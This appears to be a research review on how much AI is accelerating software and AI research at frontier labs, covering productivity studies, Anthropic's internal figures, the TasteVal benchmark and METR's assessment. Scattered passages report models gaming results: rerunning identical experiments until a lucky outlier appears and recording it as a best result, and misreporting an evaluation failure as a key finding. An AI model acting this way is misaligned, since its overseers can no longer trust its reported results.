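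Gains for individual engineers can also shrink before they reach a finished product. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites work by Demirer and colleagues, who found smaller gains in completed projects and releases than in commits, the changes that developers save. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, reports data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Up to May, developers kept their individual gains, but time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

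Some drawbacks of using AI appear only after a task is finished. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who worked with coding agents were more productive but understood their code less well. When they later had to extend it without an agent, they did about as well as people who had worked without one, because the agents had written better code, which offset the weaker understanding. PPC Land reports that in a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished only slightly faster and scored 50% on a quiz about the library, against 67% for the others. A study that measures only how quickly people finish a task misses this weaker understanding and makes AI look more useful than it is.

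Task substitution appears in ordinary companies too. Engineers in a November case study, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), often used agents for unfamiliar code, exploration, and tasks they would otherwise have put off. When they described how they lost time, about half the answers mentioned wrong or poor-quality output.

None of this replaces a randomised trial of experienced developers using current models on their own work. Stanford researchers registered *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026) in August. METR has considered shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials that assign each person to work with or without AI throughout. The second design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks from the study, but might deter even more of them from taking part.

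### A twelvefold horizon and a smaller uplift

Between March 2025 and March 2026, the longest time horizon grew from about one hour to about 12 hours, while the median uplift people reported rose from 1.3x to 2x. Even if those reports are accurate, uplift rose by only about 13% with each doubling of the horizon. A forecaster who treated the horizon as a measure of usefulness would have predicted a much larger increase.

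The two figures can diverge because a longer horizon doesn't help with meetings, review or deciding what to build, and because some of the long projects AI can now do weren't needed. A 13% gain per doubling is also a poor basis for predicting uplift near full automation, where it rises steeply under Amdahl's law.

The estimated effect on a frontier lab's progress depends heavily on the choice of measure. With Greenblatt's exponents, unchanged experiment compute and software supplying half of progress, the 1.22x uplift of the ten returning developers would raise the overall pace of progress by about 6%. The survey's highest median for value, 2x, would raise it by 23%, and the 3x for speed would raise it by about 41%. The people in these studies mostly don't work at frontier labs, and their tasks were mostly ordinary software development, so METR wants AI companies to run similar surveys on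 their own staff. It recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers and productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people using the tools.

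## What eight times more code means for research output at Anthropic

Most of the people in those studies work outside frontier labs. Anthropic has published figures on its own staff, three of which look hard to reconcile. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In April, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its overall progress by less than 2x.

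All three can be true. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and now produce eight times as much code and twice as much of everything else. In a simple economic model, their total output is four times as high. Under Greenblatt's formulas, a 4x labour uplift speeds up overall progress by only about 1.75x. But a much smaller uplift would also fit the evidence, since line counts don't measure how useful the code is and the 4x is the staff's own guess.

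### What a 4x uplift would mean

Anthropic first gave a figure of about 4x in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document it published about the model's abilities and risks. It described the figure as the average "productivity uplift" that technical staff experienced compared with having no AI. In his April piece for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt complained that outsiders could not tell what this meant or how strongly Anthropic believed it.

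Greenblatt considered one straightforward reading, a labour uplift of 4x, and thought it very unlikely. An uplift of that size would mean that AI helps as much as having all technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. He guessed about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Staff could have arrived at 4x by estimating how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, which overstates labour uplift.

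If he became convinced that 4x was right, his median for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3. (An Automated Coder is an AI such that a leading lab would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) His median for AI that matches people at AI research as a whole would move from five years to about 2.5. Most of this change would come from learning that AI was already closer to those milestones, and less from expecting faster progress. A bottom-up measurement can therefore change a forecast substantially even if the trend in capabilities stays the same.

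Anthropic's June essay answers part of the complaint. The poll asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took up only because of AI. If the answers were accurate and covered the whole job, they would be hard to reconcile with 1.55x. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was "somewhat lower" than 4x, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

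Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview gives another reason to discount first impressions. In the early weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

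### METR's objections to an earlier survey

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on staff opinion in a different survey. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated R&D. Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of the tests meant to detect whether it could automate R&D, so the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

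The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out, the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% would have had to choose the same answer as those who put it at 49%.

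METR also thought the survey's wording might lead people to understate what the model could do. The title named the safety level that the answers would help rule in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

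A larger survey with better wording would still have a calibration problem. METR doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. It is especially sceptical of guesses about how much more a model could do with better tools when respondents have had little time to use the model.

METR rated the coarse answer options and the calibration problem as significant, and the small sample and leading wording as minor. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, namely its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important research field. It also argued that Anthropic had left out an important possibility, that progress could speed up enormously before AI could fully replace researchers if AI did all the engineering,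 experiments and analysis while people still set the direction. A survey about replacement would miss this, which is one reason to ask about uplift.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer and to specify that the software improvements were "modest", and METR dropped both points from an updated version of its review. The other objections remained. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. This time Anthropic reported the answers without following up with the respondents, although it suspected that talking to them would have lowered the numbers.

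The March poll is better in that it had 130 respondents and Anthropic published more about its method in a later system card. But the same doubts about calibration apply. If the respondents overestimated their speed by as much as the developers in METR's trial did, a factor of about 1.5, their 4x estimate would shrink to 2.7x.

### Kwa's calculation

Thomas Kwa tried to avoid the problem in July by starting from what Anthropic's staff had produced. In Kwa's model, a researcher divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumes that coding took half the time before AI, which was roughly the median view among people Kwa asked. Kwa also assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that the new code is as useful per line as the old.

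The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas formula:

labour uplift = (code output)^β × (other output)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that coding used to take, and both outputs are multiples of their old levels. Eight times the code and the same amount of other work give 8^0.5, or 2.83x. If AI also raised other output by a factor of 1.3, the uplift would be 3.2x. It would take a doubling of other output to reach the 4x from the poll.

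Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β, the share of researchers' time that coding used to take, but keeps it at a half throughout. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9x if that share was 30% and 4.3x if it was 70%. Uplift exceeds 2x only if the share was more than a third.

### Two ways to get eight times the code

In the Cobb-Douglas version, researchers go on spending half their time coding however fast it becomes. Real researchers might spend less time on code because they now have plenty, or more because it has become so productive. Which they do depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here describes how well code can replace a researcher's other work. (The elasticity between researchers and chips is a separate quantity.) If researchers divide their time in the most useful way, then

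labour uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)),

code output = g^σ / uplift^(σ − 1),

where g is how much faster people code per hour. Nobody outside Anthropic has observed g, but code output is known to be 8x, so for each value of σ the two equations determine both g and the uplift.

Suppose first that code and other work are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, so more code is of little use without more thinking and planning. Researchers cut coding from 50% of their time to 17%, so to produce eight times as much code they must be coding about 23 times as fast. They use the freed time to do about 1.66 times as much other work. At this elasticity, the uplift is 1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5/1.66), or 2.75x.

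If code easily substitutes for other work, with an elasticity of 3, researchers put 95% of their time into coding, nearly double the old share. They then need to be only 4.2 times as fast per hour to produce eight times the code. They do only a tenth as much other work, but the extra code largely makes up for it, and uplift is 3.07x.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift |
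|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

These worlds differ greatly in how fast people code but barely in uplift. Researchers would have produced far more than eight times as much code if it were both very quick to write and a good substitute for other work, and less than eight times as much if it were neither. An estimate based on the amount of code produced therefore depends less on σ than one based on coding speed, because the amount also reflects how people chose to spend their time.

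The close agreement is partly luck, as Kwa explains. For small changes in σ around 1, the effect on uplift disappears when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure. At 16x the code, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.2x to 4.9x. If Anthropic's code output keeps growing, forecasters will need to know σ.

Anthropic could estimate σ by recording what share of their time researchers spend coding. If that share has hardly changed since before AI, σ is close to 1. Kwa considers values below 0.5 implausible, because researchers would then have to code more than 23 times as fast while spending less than 17% of their time on it. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, code output could not have risen eightfold. Even if coding were instant, researchers could at most double their other work by giving it all their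 time, so they could use at most twice as much code.

### How much is the extra code worth?

The calculation treats all lines of code as equal, which Anthropic doesn't. The company calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, though it adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines.

AI probably helps most with code where mistakes matter least. Kwa accounts for this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts, with a much smaller speedup on the latter. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, eight times the code could mean they now write low-stakes code 23 times as fast and high-stakes code less than three times as fast. Uplift is then about 2.5x, and it ranges from 2.33x to 2.66x across the splits Kwa finds plausible.

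AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's central estimate is 1.83. Dividing by this reduces Anthropic's 8x to 4.4x, and the uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa doubts the true correction is much larger than a factor of two. Anthropic's code output per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it, and more than tripled in the next six months. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced, so most of that later growth must have another cause.

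The extra code could still be mostly code that hardly matters. METR's staff have used AI to write code they would not have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, or a redo of a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa argues that such code must be worth something, since people choose to spend time on it. Suppose AI makes it 25 times as fast to produce, and an hour spent on it is worth as much as an hour of ordinary coding by hand. Each piece is then worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code that would take as long to write by hand.

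That argument holds only if researchers choose what is most useful for their research. They may also code more because directing AI is fun, as Kwa concedes. Claude also sometimes produces work of no value on its own. On one optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result.

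Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, and that about 2.5x is a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's 2025 trial, thinks 2x is plausible but that Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Anthropic would then be producing only about 2.5 times as much real code, and Kwa's simplest formula would give an uplift of 1.6x, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess. So the whole disagreement between Kwa and Greenblatt could depend on whether a typical new line is worth about a third as much as an old one.

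Rush also questions whose code Anthropic is counting. The 8x is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it includes people who don't do research. If the increase came mainly from product engineers, research would have sped up less. Kwa thinks changes in who contributes are unlikely to matter much, but Anthropic could settle the point by publishing separate figures for its research teams.

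### Why progress hasn't doubled

Anthropic's estimate that overall progress had sped up by less than 2x does little to narrow the range of possible uplifts. On Greenblatt's assumptions, an uplift of 1.55x speeds up overall progress by about 1.2x, 2.5x speeds it up by 1.4x, and even 4x speeds it up by less than 2x.

There is more disagreement about how much uplift it would take to double the pace of progress. Greenblatt puts it at about 5.3x, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. If software supplies two-thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, Anthropic's figure implies an exponent on labour of about 0.25, which is less than half of Greenblatt's 0.55 and below the lowest value he calls somewhat plausible. With that exponent, an uplift of 4x would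 make progress only about 1.3x as fast.

Greenblatt is very sceptical that a 40x labour uplift would only double the pace of progress, and he asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it privately. He allows that the company may have made a weaker claim, that its survey, which mostly captures people's impressions, might produce a figure of 40x by the time the pace had doubled. In that case, the figure can't be used to estimate labour uplift. Kwa notes that the method behind the "less than 2x" estimate isn't public either.

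Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a warning threshold and counts only acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop, and hiring or buying chips could trigger a threshold based on total progress. Kwa points out that this can exclude much of the increase in research effort. If experiment compute grew eightfold over two years while labour uplift reached 3.5x, research effort would be about five times as high, but AI alone would have only just doubled it.

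When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it still saw no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI, even though its engineers merged eight times as much code that quarter. The two findings cover mostly different periods, because a new model's scores reflect the help its developers had while building it. Any effect of the extra code on the pace of progress would therefore appear only in later models.

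## Measuring research judgement

Faster coding speeds up research only if it leads to experiments worth running. Experiments also need chips, so a lab that can code ten times as many still has to choose the few it has the chips to run. Anthropic thinks its staff are still better than Claude at this kind of judgement. The results of two tests from autumn 2026 seem to conflict on how long that will last. In one, the best AI chose experiments better than human experts did. In the other, no model completed any task to the standard a research group expects of its employees.

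### What good choices are worth

Imagine two researchers with identical chips, one of whom needs twenty experiments to find an improvement that the other finds in ten. The better researcher gets as much out of one chip as the other would get out of two. Research taste therefore acts as a multiplier on experiment compute, and Greenblatt's formula becomes

research effort = labour^0.55 × (taste × compute)^0.45,

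where the taste of the lab's current staff counts as 1.

In the hypothetical lab where AI does 75% of the work, research effort is 2.1x its old level and the overall pace is 1.6x. If AI also chose experiments twice as well as the staff do, effort would rise to 2.9x and the pace to about 2x. Faster work alone would produce the same result only if labour uplift rose from 4x to about 7x.

Research taste matters even more if researchers and chips substitute poorly for each other. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research effort has a ceiling of about 2.2x, and doubling taste would raise it to about 4.4x.

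A lab gets this benefit only if AI chooses better than the people who would otherwise have chosen. Forecasters therefore want to know when AI will overtake good researchers, and how quickly it will pull ahead after that.

### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) covers designing experiments and interpreting their results. It does not cover picking a problem worth solving, because the test supplies the research problem.

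TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so the answers don't end up in training data. They have published one other task, which they decided not to use. In it, a researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the chosen text, and the score depends on how well this model predicts clean text in each language. The pool contains over a billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher must decide how many times to repeat the Zulu pages and how strictly to filter the German ones. A sensible first experiment is to give every language an equal share without filtering, as a baseline.

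The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The same coder works for every model and every human expert, so programming skill is no advantage. Another AI rejects descriptions so vague that the coder would have to make research decisions. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip and runs one experiment at a time. The researcher sees a score after each submission, but the final result comes from hidden data.

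Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach the score that the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2x. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the multiplier is based on how much compute the expert needed to match it. The expert matched the final score of OpenAI's o1 with about 7% of the compute, so o1 gets 0.07x. Jaffe and Sherburn average these ratios over six attempts per task and then over the tasks. They compare the oldest and newest models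 with the expert indirectly, through other models, because a direct comparison can't distinguish between very weak models or measure how far a strong one exceeds the expert's best score.

### Models overtake the experts

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03x | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22x |
| o1 | 0.07x | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22x |
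| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12x | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37x |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28x | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84x | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01x |
| Best human expert on each task | 1x | | 1x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60x | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13x |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72x | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09x |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30x | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14x |

Of the models in standard runs, only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts. It also cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human. Claude Opus 5.0 scored 0.58x at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29x at its highest, so a lab may be able to save experiment compute by letting its AI think more.

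Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since GPT-5.2 came out that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The break in the trend is well supported statistically, but its date is less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their data, the break fell on GPT-5.2 about half the time and usually on a nearby release otherwise.

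The models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear break in the trend. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold while the final score rose by only 13%.

Both trends can be right because improvements get harder to find as a project goes on. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining the last few per cent, a slightly better model can match the expert's final score in half the time. A steady rise in final scores could then produce a sudden rise in the compute multiplier as models approach the expert's level, which may explain part of the break. The compute multiplier is the relevant measure for a lab that wants the same results from less compute, but the slower trend may be a better guide to results that its staff could not have reached at all.

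The best models won by combining known methods well. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, and it found none with a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent anything either, as about 72% of their submissions combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed part of one. TasteVal therefore provides almost no evidence about whether models or human experts are better at having new ideas.

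The models' scores also don't reflect how poorly they accounted for random variation between runs. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result held up.

Models' ability to predict experimental results, another skill behind good taste, has improved gradually. Models received descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with earlier results, and had to predict each experiment's score. Since GPT-4 Turbo, they have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

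### Turning the trend into a forecast

To use these results in forecasting models, Jaffe and Sherburn compared each AI's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point increase in ECI, compared with every 15.7 points before. Cunningham and colleagues equate 15 points with a tenfold increase in effective compute, so 4.6 points is roughly a doubling of effective compute. Taste, as measured by the multiplier, therefore now seems to double each time effective compute does.

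Labs can gain that many points quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported 174 for its successor, Fable 5.2, in November. If the trend held, those eight points would make Fable 5.2 about 3.3 times as good as Fable 5.1 at choosing experiments, although TasteVal's published results don't include Fable 5.2.

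The AI Futures Model simulates AI taking over coding and then the rest of research. One of its inputs is how fast taste improves as AI becomes more capable. Before TasteVal, forecasters had to set this rate by judgement. The August 2026 estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project imply that taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Jaffe and Sherburn changed this to 4.6 points, kept his other estimates and ran 10,000 simulations.

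| Result | Doubling every 8 points | Doubling every 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "taste-only singularity" | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

In a taste-only singularity, AI with better taste speeds up research, which produces AI with still better taste. Each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even if AI improves research in no other way.

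The second forecasting model comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who asked when AI could speed up algorithmic progress on its own. In their model, this requires each additional ECI point to raise the natural logarithm of research effort by more than 0.154, or effort itself by about 17%. They estimated the actual increase in the logarithm at about 0.09 from reports of uplift, but left out taste. Including taste, with a doubling every 4.6 points, adds ln 2 / 4.6, or 0.151, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI. If that share were half, taste would contribute about 0.075, roughly half of the required increase.

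The rest must come from AI researchers getting more done with the compute they run on. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this gain at between 0.15 and 0.3 per ECI point. In a fully automated lab, progress would sustain itself if the figure were above about 0.21, as it is in most of their range. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, only the upper half of the range would be enough, and even that would be too low once experiments took up more than about 30% of spending. In this model, the faster growth in taste makes a large difference only once people do almost none of the research.

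### Will the gains carry over?

Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They assume that taste improves as much per ECI point in frontier research as it does on their tasks, and that this rate will continue. For the AI Futures Model, they also assume that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as taste.

AI's rate of improvement on TasteVal could also hold for frontier research, even if AI is worse at frontier research. If its multiplier in a real lab were a fifth as high as on TasteVal but also doubled every three months, it would reach any given level about seven months later.

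A small experiment provides some support for this. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data that models normally use to check their progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x and Opus 4.5's from 0.14x to 0.057x. Both fell by roughly the same proportion, so the newer model kept its large lead. But with two models and four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and a difference in growth rates could easily have gone unnoticed.

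A bigger worry is that good judgement in small experiments may not carry over to large ones. TasteVal's experiments run on one chip and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, while a frontier lab may have to wait weeks to learn whether an idea works in a large training run. For example, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a safety project on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the target performance gap, against 23% for the two human researchers, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

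The measured rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from one doubling per 3.1 ECI points to one per 8.8, so it includes the 8 points that Kokotajlo had assumed. TasteVal is a good reason to expect taste to improve faster than forecasters thought, but it doesn't rule out the old estimate or the later dates that follow from it.

### Judgement in everyday research

Anthropic has tested Claude models' judgement on decisions from its own research. It reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments at which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's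 next step was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the human 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had made a poor decision, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. A model could do well on this test and still choose worse than the researchers whenever they were right. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human's choice only as a baseline for comparing models. The improvement over five months is meaningful, though a single Claude model judged the suggestions and nobody carried them out.

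Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, where they did much worse. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, from February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. By October, Epoch AI had expanded this to 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research projects, and graded models against the standards it sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

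In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. On TasteVal, the same AI had used experiment compute about 1.6 times as efficiently as the best human experts.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that still no model met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have almost the same ECI score. This gap casts some doubt on forecasts that convert ECI points into research taste. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

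Models did no better when Epoch AI asked them for something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Sol apparently copied older methods, and achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement and repeated almost identical runs until one looked better by chance. Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training and started to implement its method, but gave up after several failed experiments, whereas an AI with good taste would have persisted with an idea that was known to work.

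### How test design produces both results

TasteVal gives models less opportunity to show some of the faults that Epoch AI found. Its rules require the researcher to continue until the computing budget runs out, and the software prevents it from stopping early. A model that would normally settle for its first attempt therefore has to keep looking for a better one. It also gets a reliable score after each submission, so a bad choice wastes at most a few hours of computing. The final score depends only on the trained model or other product it submits, so it is not penalized for misunderstanding why its method worked, whereas at Epoch AI that misunderstanding would spoil the report.

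The two tests also show progress differently. A compute multiplier rises with every small improvement, but work for Epoch AI passes only if it meets every requirement. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an AI's chances of meeting each one are independent. At 65% per requirement, it would complete the task about 1% of the time. At 82% it would do so 14% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Real mistakes tend to occur together, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an AI can improve a great deal before it passes almost anything, and then quickly start passing many tasks.

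Epoch AI also removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing mastered tasks, models could continue to fail every task in the test while taking over more of the group's work.

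## METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Tests of single tasks can't establish whether a lab's research as a whole has sped up. In autumn 2026, METR sent its own staff to Anthropic to try to find out. They measured the trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores, as a top-down forecaster would, and used interviews and internal data to judge how much of any change came from AI. In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

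### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's assessment took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work and interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

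Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or the unreleased models, so for those models it relied largely on scores Anthropic supplied.

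Readers outside the company can check even less, because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did not want to give competitors confidential details that would help them move faster. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

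The unpublished evidence may be stronger than what METR published, but METR doesn't present it as decisive. Much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3x or 3x the old one. Its staff also weren't unanimous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement of about 2x to most of those who worked on the assessment.

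Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR's surprise is one reason to take the conclusion seriously.

### Estimating a change of slope

The main evidence that METR could publish is the trend in the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple way to test such a trend for acceleration is to plot each model's score against its date and fit two straight lines that meet at a break:

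score = a + b × t before the break,

score = a + c × t after it,

where t is the time since the break and a is the score at that moment. The acceleration is c / b, the new slope divided by the old one. METR put the break at October 2025 and estimated the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9x, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old rate between October 2025 and October 2026.

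The interval is wide because a lab produces only a handful of frontier models a year, so one unusually good or bad model can change the slope of the second line. The interval also does not account for uncertainty about the method, including where to place the break, which models to count and what date to give each one. Across METR's alternative analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1x, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9x.

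The choice of which developers' models to include matters especially. The estimate fell from 1.9x to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9x exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the others' scores are a poor guide to real progress and 1.9x is the better estimate. METR's overall judgement of about 2x suggests that it gave more weight to the second explanation, or to evidence it could not publish.

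A real change of slope can still have causes other than AI. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Matheus Popst pointed out that the growth of the ECI had already nearly doubled in 2024, at least 18 months before AI was much help to researchers writing code. Popst suggested that labs were scaling up methods that start from a very low base and soon become expensive, which would speed up progress only for a while. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when that earlier acceleration started, so the 1.9x is measured against the already faster pace. But if a change in training methods nearly doubled the pace once, another could have helped double it again. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025.

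### Was Mythos a one-off jump?

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its AECI score was well above the previous trend. Some people saw this as the start of an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations: a fluke or a period of catching up, an unusually large increase in compute, the arrival of general agentic skills, and faster researchers.

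Sceptics favoured the second explanation. If Mythos was simply much larger than its predecessors, its size would explain both its scores and the jump in the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged, and writing code faster doesn't give a lab more chips. In that case, progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards. Nobody outside Anthropic knew the size of the training run. One speculative estimate, about 10^27 FLOP, was roughly on the long-term trend for frontier models, but a run of that size could still have been a large step for Anthropic.

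A single jump can easily look like a new slope. Suppose a lab's score has been rising by one point a month and never speeds up, except that six months after October 2025 it releases a model that adds nine points at once. Fitting a line through the next twelve monthly scores, starting from the October score, gives a slope of 1.87 points a month, almost exactly the acceleration METR found. The table compares the lab's scores with that line, in points gained since October 2025:

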